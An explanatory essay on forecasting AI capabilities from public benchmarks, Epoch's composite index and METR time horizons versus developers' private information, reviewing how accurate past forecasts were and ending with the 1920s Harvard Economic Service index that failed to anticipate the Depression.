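# Forecasting AI Capabilities: Public Benchmarks and Developers' Private Information

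## What is being forecast, and what evidence is there to forecast it from?

AI capability forecasting is predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Capability here means what a system can do when someone competent sets it up and prompts it, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

Forecasts of AI capabilities rest on public benchmark scores and on developers' private information. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. The private information is what companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic know about their own unreleased models and research. Outsiders learn part of it from documents the companies publish, from evaluators the companies give access to, and from conversation and leaks. How useful each kind of evidence is depends on what one is trying to forecast.

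### Four different targets

People who argue about AI progress are often forecasting different things. There are at least four:

1. The next public score on a named benchmark, such as the best result on a particular mathematics test at the end of next year.
2. The general capability of the best released model, across many kinds of task.
3. The capability of the best unreleased model, which may be months ahead of anything on sale.
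4. Usefulness in real work, meaning how much more a person or a company gets done with the model than without it.

The same evidence can be excellent for forecasting one of these and close to worthless for another. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that since 2024 leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to law. It also reports that about 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much higher. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that the next leading model would score about 90% would have been right that year and the next, even though the prediction had almost nothing to do with how much the models were improving.

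Estimates of AI progress can also change when unreleased models are included. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Among other things, it estimated the company's acceleration, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR estimated 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models. The difference proves little by itself, because METR's 95% confidence interval, given as 1.5 to 2.8 in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, includes both figures. The shape of the trend is more informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the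 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues that this interpretation doesn't hold once the internal models are included.

Usefulness is the hardest target to forecast from test scores. Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks whose answers a program can check. Office work depends on other people and on goals that change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. Lee expects the gap between what researchers can measure and what people care about to grow as models take on longer tasks. METR's notes on the limits of time horizons (2026) explain that estimating a speed-up in research from test results also requires knowing how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Benchmarks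 do not contain those data, which would have to come from something like screen recordings.

### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks, with 198 science questions that have four options each. The evaluator sends the model a question, a short program extracts the chosen letter from the reply, and the score is the share of correct letters. Even so, *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results, lists four software packages with four different prompts and with settings for the randomness of the model's answers that range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied these choices for one OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce that spread.

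The choices matter more when the model has to act rather than just answer. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes bugs in real software, the score depends on the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, memory handling and number of attempts. Changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The computer the model works on also affects the result. Engineers at Anthropic found that, under strict memory limits, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

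The evaluator then grades the result, using a suite of tests for code and often a second language model for open answers. The choice of grading model can shift the score. Finally, the evaluator needs reliable access to the model being tested. Epoch found that some companies hosting open models returned errors or cut replies short, and it counted failed requests as wrong answers when it compared hosts. Forecasting the next public score therefore partly means forecasting who will run the test and with what software.

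### One number from many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get past this by joining many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

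expected score = σ(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how fast the score rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of identical difficulty: on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%, while on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

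Epoch estimates C, D and a together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. If one model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores help to place a model tested only on the old benchmark on the same scale as a model tested only on the new one. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for others from independent leaderboards, and uses developers' reported scores for some, mostly older, benchmarks.

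A made-up example shows why a test's difficulty matters so much. Model A has a capability of 150 and Model B a capability of 155. Both take three benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Model A | Model B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too easy | 110 | 99.97% | 99.99% | 0.02 |
| Well matched | 150 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| Far too hard | 195 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.02 |

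Suppose each benchmark has 200 questions. Model B should get about 46 more right than Model A on the well-matched benchmark, but the expected gap on the other two is only 0.04 of a question. Both models will very probably get everything right on the easy benchmark and everything wrong on the hard one, and the results would be much the same if Model B were at 170. The easy and hard benchmarks therefore show only that both models are well above 110 and well below 195.

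Using the formula to estimate C from a score also shows that noise matters more near the top of the scale. An error of one percentage point shifts the estimate by 0.2 points when the score is near 50%, but by about 5 points when it is near 99%, which is the full difference between the two models. Partly for this reason, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

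The index is simple because it assumes that one number can describe what a model can do, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch also treats a ten-point gain as the same size anywhere on the scale, which follows from its assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well, and it would stretch some gaps between models and shrink others. This would barely change the ranking of models, but it would have more effect on claims about how fast capability is growing.

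### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

To estimate it, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, and falls back on expert estimates where it has no reliable timings. The suite has about 230 tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Last, METR fits a curve through the results:

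probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is nearly the ECI formula, with the logarithm of the horizon replacing capability and the logarithm of task length replacing difficulty.

The 80% horizon is read from the same curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a typical β of roughly 0.6, with task length measured in doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of about five, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour. The ratio varies between real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*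 reported that, on METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a factor of almost eleven.

Both figures come from the same fitted curve, so they are not separate measurements. If a model improves only on long tasks that it had mostly been failing, the curve becomes flatter, and METR notes that the model's 80% horizon can then fall.

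A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

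Time horizons and the ECI tend to move together. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among models held out for testing. This is some evidence that neither measure just reflects its particular choice of tasks. It does not independently confirm the current ECI, though, because Epoch now includes METR's time horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks.

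### From the end of training to release

Both measures reach the public late. For example, The Indian Express reports that in July 2026 Anthropic finished training a system codenamed Model 2 in METR's report. The company could then run any public or internal test on it, and its staff could start using it in their own research, while outsiders could see only the scores of older models.

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and they interviewed staff. For some weeks, a few people outside the company therefore knew roughly what insiders knew, but the public did not. METR published its report on 5 November, revealing that Model 2 existed, when its training had ended, and that two more models had followed it by October. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most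 useful. Model 2 was still unreleased more than three months after its training ended.

At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and the tests the company ran on it, and customers can try the model. Some outside testers start earlier. METR and Epoch both tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. But METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, its testing takes at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. A model's usefulness takes longest to establish, because people have to change how they work before anyone can measure the result. The developer's staff have a head start of months on this too.

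### The channels compared

| Channel | Delay | Possible checks | Publisher's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Days to weeks after release | Others can rerun open tests and compare results | Independent evaluators want people to trust and use their numbers; developers prefer to quote tests on which they do well |
| System card | Usually none after release, but months after training in some cases | Outsiders can rerun the public tests, not the internal ones | To present the model as strong and safe enough to sell |
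| Risk report (a developer's periodic account of the dangers of its models) | Weeks to months after the events | A reviewer with access to the non-public evidence | To show that the company has its risks in hand |
| Internal usage data | Whatever the company chooses | Outsiders can test the reasoning, not the records | To impress investors, customers and recruits, or to back up a warning |
| Outside evaluator with access | Weeks to months | The evaluator sees internal data; readers see what survives redaction | The evaluator wants a name for independence and also future access; the developer wants credit for openness without helping rivals |
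| Informal contact | Days, sometimes ahead of the event | Comparison with unconnected sources, or waiting | The speaker may want to impress, to promote an employer or to raise an alarm |

Developers' scores on public tests are the easiest of their claims to check, and Epoch AI found that most self-reported GPQA results agreed closely with its own runs. Risk reports are harder to check. One Anthropic report drew on internal test suites and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's review of that report (2026) found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things. Without an outside reviewer, readers would have had little to compare with the company's own interpretation. The evidence in risk reports can also be months old. A later report, Anthropic's second, was published in mid-August 2026 and covered February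 to July (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), so its oldest material was half a year old.

Internal usage data require even more interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code was still worth what it had been before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling and his conclusion. The dispute is about how much the lines are worth, which the published line count cannot settle.

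An evaluator with access can examine the information behind such figures, but only on terms the developer accepts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

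Information from informal contact is not redacted, and it can arrive faster than through any other channel. But it comes without a method or a margin of error, and often without a named person to hold responsible if it is wrong.

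## How accurate have forecasts from public benchmark trends been?

Forecasts based on public benchmark scores have a practical advantage over those based on inside information because anyone can check them once the date arrives. The record so far is short but fairly consistent. Over periods of about a year, extending the recent trend in benchmark scores has usually come close to the actual result. When forecasters missed, they mostly guessed too low, and they were less accurate on revenue than on most benchmark scores.

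### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, ran the most complete test so far. Around the start of 2025, it asked people to forecast what five benchmark scores, developers' revenue and several other measures would be at the end of the year. It recruited mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the outcomes.

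The forecasters were an unusual group. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their outlook was close to that of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply.

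The survey covered four benchmarks besides SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Cybench's tasks come from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld's are simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that 0 is the performance of the code the model starts from and 1 is the level human experts reach.

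| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 44% |

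OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, and the table uses the starting values that include it. The last column shows the rise the median forecaster expected divided by the actual rise.

That column makes the SWE-bench Verified forecast look worse than the seven-point miss suggests. The record rose by only nine points, and the median forecaster expected sixteen. Forecasters had argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They had also pointed out that developers tune their models for this particular test. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. One clue is that all the models it had run on the test had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% therefore required a single model to do better than all of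 those models put together. (The benchmark has since fallen out of favour because of faults in its questions.)

On Cybench, the forecasters erred in the other direction. Some reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. So part of the error came from wrong guesses about what companies would disclose.

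The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. The median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median made after o3 was around 10% too high, so combining all the forecasts cancelled much of the error. The starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose tests tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI had measured o3 at 18.7% at most, while OpenAI claimed about 25%.

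Some of the other outcomes are also uncertain. The final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had scored Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period.

Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their own uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. The share was 70% for Cybench, 77% for FrontierMath and between 85% and 87% for the other three benchmarks, for an average of 81%. This is a good result, but it rests on five outcomes from a single year, and scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

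### Revenue and risk levels

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey gave the three companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Even people who were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else did not expect this growth. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

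The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in four areas. OpenAI later dropped persuasion as a category, which left three questions with an answer:

| Would OpenAI raise the level? | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |

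One way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Brier score = (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

The median forecaster did very slightly worse than the 0.25 scored by answering 50% to every question. Three related questions are too few to prove much, but a plausible explanation for the largest error is that forecasters underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. They were also forecasting a company's judgement about its own product, which depends on more than what the product can do.

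### A longer history of guessing too low

Earlier forecasters did much worse than the AI Digest's. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began commissioning forecasts of the best scores at the end of each June on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

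Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, which turned out well. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his probability distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind, the platform he had commissioned, did badly on MMLU. Its median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt warned that this was too low because combining two already published methods should give about 74%.

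He had also written down his reasons, so he could check them afterwards. They were mostly right, but he had assumed that models would get bigger without also training on more data, and he had not considered that the next leading model might train on less specialised mathematics than the previous record-holder. His forecast came close partly because these two oversights had opposite effects on it.

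In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would be above 55%. The Minerva model had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, and many of them had missed the news. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups still underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

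The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The pattern has continued in the panel's forecasts. The median expert predicted that the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute says the forecasting question will resolve at 33% or more.

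The AI Digest's forecasters may have done better because the survey showed them the current scores, and many of them extended the trend from there. The forecasters who most clearly neglected to do this, on Cybench, contributed to the group's largest underestimate of a test score. The survey's data don't support the idea that the group did better because it expected rapid progress. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the AI benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference was well within chance.

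There is still little evidence on how accurate these forecasts have been. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, with the researchers directing and checking it.) One year of good results on five benchmarks is also weak evidence that forecasts running to 2030 will be accurate.

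AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the next large test, a survey with the AI Digest covering benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. The survey's year-end questions can't be scored yet. A few individual predictions for 2026 have already failed, including one that *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed in August. The forecaster had doubted that an AI system would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old in 2026 without special training or much help from the surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and Claude Fable 5 finished another in June in about 50 hours.

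### Extending the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues backtested their composite index by fitting a straight line to the best models' scores up to September 2024, extending it for a year, and comparing the forecast with the actual scores. The forecast was slightly too low.

They had picked the date to make the test as hard as possible, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month and every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model. Extrapolating the trend therefore produced only a small error despite a major change in how companies built their models.

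The result depends on where the line starts, though. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. Someone in September 2024 could reasonably have argued that only the GPT-4 era was relevant, but a line through those two models reaches only about 2.0 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. That forecast is too low by more than a year's progress, at the average rate of 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. Their own line did better, probably because it also used earlier models, from a period of faster improvement.

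A more recent example uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, and Epoch scored it at 154.7. The frontier was rising by about 15 points a year, based on data up to that month. GPT-6 Astra followed 266 days later, on 3 September 2026.

forecast = 154.7 + 15 × 266/365 = 165.6

Astra scored 167, so the forecast was 1.4 points too low, or about five weeks of progress. Assuming no progress would have given an error of 12 points. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, and using that rate would have given an error of 8 points.

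The 1.4-point error is limited evidence of accuracy, partly because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as new scores come in, which changes old models' values. These values often differ by up to a point between editions. For example, Gemini 3 Pro is at 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and at 153.1 in the September 2026 data. The difference for GPT-5.2 Pro is about 3 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point error. It is at 155.1 in the September data but at about 152 in the table Epoch AI used to compare American and Chinese models.

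The forecast's apparent accuracy also depends on the date of the check. On 1 September, when Epoch collected its data, the highest score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. The same forecast would have been about three points too high that day, but two days later it was too low. Epoch fits its line only to models that set a record on release, so the line is best read as a forecast of the next record-breaking model's score. The best score on any given day will usually be somewhat below the line.

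The growth rate is also uncertain, because it depends on which models are included. In the September data, a line fitted only to the nine record-setting reasoning models released up to December 2025 rises by 13.1 points a year. It reaches 163.8 on the day of Astra's release, which is 3.2 points too low. Adding the record-setting models from early 2026 gives Epoch AI's current estimate of 14 points a year.

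Epoch also publishes a range that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. For 3 September the range was 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra fell well inside it. But that range spans almost nine points, or seven to eight months of progress. By 12 November the trend line had reached 168.0, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. A model released then could have beaten Astra's 167 by up to about seven points and still fit the trend.

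### Extending time horizons

Time horizons grow exponentially, so a small difference in the assumed growth rate soon produces a large difference in the forecast. GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025. METR measured its 50% time horizon at 214 minutes on the task suite introduced in January 2026, compared with 137 minutes on the older suite. Claude Opus 4.6 was released 182 days after GPT-5.

forecast = 214 minutes × 2^(182 / doubling time in days)

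METR has published several doubling times, depending on which models it includes in the fit:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 6.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 9.3 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 14.7 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours. The long-run trend was therefore much too slow, and the other two were off by about a fifth in opposite directions.

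This isn't an entirely fair test of the faster rates, because METR published them in January 2026, after seeing several models newer than GPT-5. Someone forecasting in August 2025 would have had the slow rate as the standard estimate. But as Ho and colleagues note, METR had already raised the possibility in its original study that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four during 2024. A four-month doubling time gives a forecast of 10 hours, which is closer than any of the three in the table.

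The two measurements are also not strictly comparable. The figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's January 2026 table, while the one for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours, in line with METR's figure before the correction. The 89-day fit was almost right by that figure, and the correction is about as large as the difference between a good forecast and a mediocre one.

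A forecast depends on which years of data it includes. A long window includes more models, so one unusual release changes the estimate less, but it averages over periods when progress may have had different causes. A short window shows a change of pace sooner, but it includes few models, so a chance run of strong releases can look like a trend. The error from choosing the wrong window grows quickly as the forecast extends further ahead. Two years after GPT-5's release, a 207-day doubling time implies a time horizon of about 41 hours, while an 89-day doubling time implies about 1,050 hours, or half a working year.

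Forecasters still seem to lean towards the slow rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. Here are the median answers, with the doubling times they imply:

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
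|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts roughly matched METR's trend since 2019, although METR had published much faster estimates three months earlier. Those estimates are for the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon may not grow at the same rate. If it did, a 131-day doubling time would give an 80% horizon of 5.8 hours by the end of the year. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so many respondents may not have taken it into account.

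METR's own measurements of the 50% horizon can no longer settle such questions, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

### Could the curve be levelling off?

All these extrapolations assume that the past pattern continues. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a curve that flattens out at least as well as one that keeps doubling. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

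horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and σ is the same logistic function that the ECI uses. The curve rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then slows. METR had said that a fit of this kind put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

Both sides can look at the same points and disagree because a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential one well below its ceiling. Results from the early models therefore fit both curves about equally well, and the choice between them depends on the last few models.

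How errors are measured also matters. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives nearly all the weight to the recent models with the longest horizons. Their curve missed by about 5 minutes on average and METR's exponential by about 18, but METR had not fitted its curve to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. They tested their curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

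Later models provide a better test of the simple curve, and they exceed its ceiling. If the inflection was in June 2025, the ceiling is twice the curve's height on that date. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes two months later, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the dataset, reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the newer suite. The newer suite gives higher values, but raising the ceiling in proportion to the increase in GPT-5's score brings it only to about seven hours.

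Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, which these results don't refute. It treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would pass its own in June 2026. When one technology levels off as another starts to improve quickly, the product of their curves can look exponential for years. On this view, extending METR's trend assumes that something new will arrive each time an old method levels off. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, and their aim was to show how fragile the forecasts are.

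This seems to me the right way to state the disagreement, except that the bet has proved right at least once, because reasoning models arrived at about the time the older approach slowed. The ECI shows no sign of flattening either. Astra set the ECI record three months after the second inflection date, but that is a short time, and the ECI measures something broader than time horizons.

Other observers suspect that progress is instead speeding up. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview within about two months, Todd asked whether an acceleration had begun. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the ECI, close to the trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run, and noted that one model should barely change an estimate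 of a trend.

Statistical tests for acceleration warrant similar caution. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real.

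The evidence for a change of pace in 2024 is stronger, because the change appears in two measures and has lasted. Epoch AI finds that the growth rate of the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024 and that the growth rate of METR's time horizons rose by 40% in October 2024. The public data for 2026 are less clear. The three models that have set records since Mythos (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) were all above Epoch's trend line, but each by less than two points, which is well within the line's 90% range.

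## Why did well-known economic indices stop predicting the economy?

Extending an index's trend to predict an outcome works only while the index keeps its past relation to that outcome. Economists have relied on such relations for more than a century, and several of the best known have broken down.

### The Harvard Economic Service

In the 1920s, economists at the Harvard Economic Service sold business forecasts to American companies for $100 a year. The forecasts came from a chart that the statistician Warren Persons had designed. It had curves for speculation (A), business activity (B) and money (C).

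Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, describe how the service built the curves. It changed the ingredients over the years, but curve A combined industrial share prices with bank clearings in New York. Curve B combined commodity prices with payments from bank accounts elsewhere, and curve C used the interest rate on commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. For each ingredient, the service:

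1. removed the usual seasonal pattern;
2. picked a similar series to stand for the long-term trend (for commercial paper rates, the average yield on ten long-dated railway bonds);
3. took the percentage gap between the ingredient and its trend, and divided it by a standard deviation so that volatile series wouldn't dominate;
4. averaged the results into a curve.

The main rule was that when curve A fell, curve B would start to fall six to twelve months later. The role of curve C was less clear, because the service sometimes treated low interest rates as a sign that business would improve and sometimes as an after-effect of the last recession.

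The rule fits the data from 1904 to 1913 very well, but the service had found it by searching exhaustively through statistics from the same years. The service left out the First World War, arguing that government control of industry had disrupted the normal pattern. Sambor (2016), in *Celebrated, Criticized, and Copied Around the World*, quotes a 1923 advertisement claiming that the method had "stood up under an eleven-year test". The test was essentially the pre-war chart, so it showed only that the rule described the data Persons had used to find it.

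The chart then did well on new data. Curve A was 1.69 in July 1919 and 1.62 in November, then fell to 0.38 by February 1920. Curve B peaked in July 1920, and industrial production fell by a third between early 1920 and the spring of 1921. Curve A's lead over production was shorter than its lead over Curve B, because production had already peaked in January and February 1920. The service told potential customers that it had warned of this slump six months ahead. Its subscribers rose from 740 in 1921 to 2,395 in 1924.

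The service's director, Charles Bullock, also promoted the method abroad. *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting* (Friedman, 2009) describes Bullock's agreements to collaborate with John Maynard Keynes in Britain, Lucien March in France and Corrado Gini in Italy, among others. These contacts helped the service follow business conditions in other countries, but the partners had different ideas about what forecasts were for. According to Sambor, Keynes suggested in 1924 that governments should do more to steer the economy. Bullock replied that the service's work was to interpret and forecast, not to advocate policies.

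Some economists doubted the chart itself. Karl Karsten, an associate of the Yale economist Irving Fisher, argued in 1926 that its curves did not lag behind one another as the service assumed, which made the service's forecasts much less certain.

Curve A, which tracked speculation, was expected to turn six to twelve months before curve B, which tracked business. In 1929, curve A peaked in September, two months after curve B. The relation had looked strange for years, as share prices soared without a matching boom in business. Between January 1926 and September 1929, curve A rose from 1.8 to 10.6, while curve B stayed between about 0.5 and 2.

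In its weekly letters, the service did predict a mild recession that spring. In May it wrote that "the signs pointing to recession continue to pile up". By September curve A was rising again, and the service became more optimistic. After the crash in October, it called a depression improbable and forecast a recovery for the following spring. In June 1931, it was still telling subscribers that business had begun to improve.

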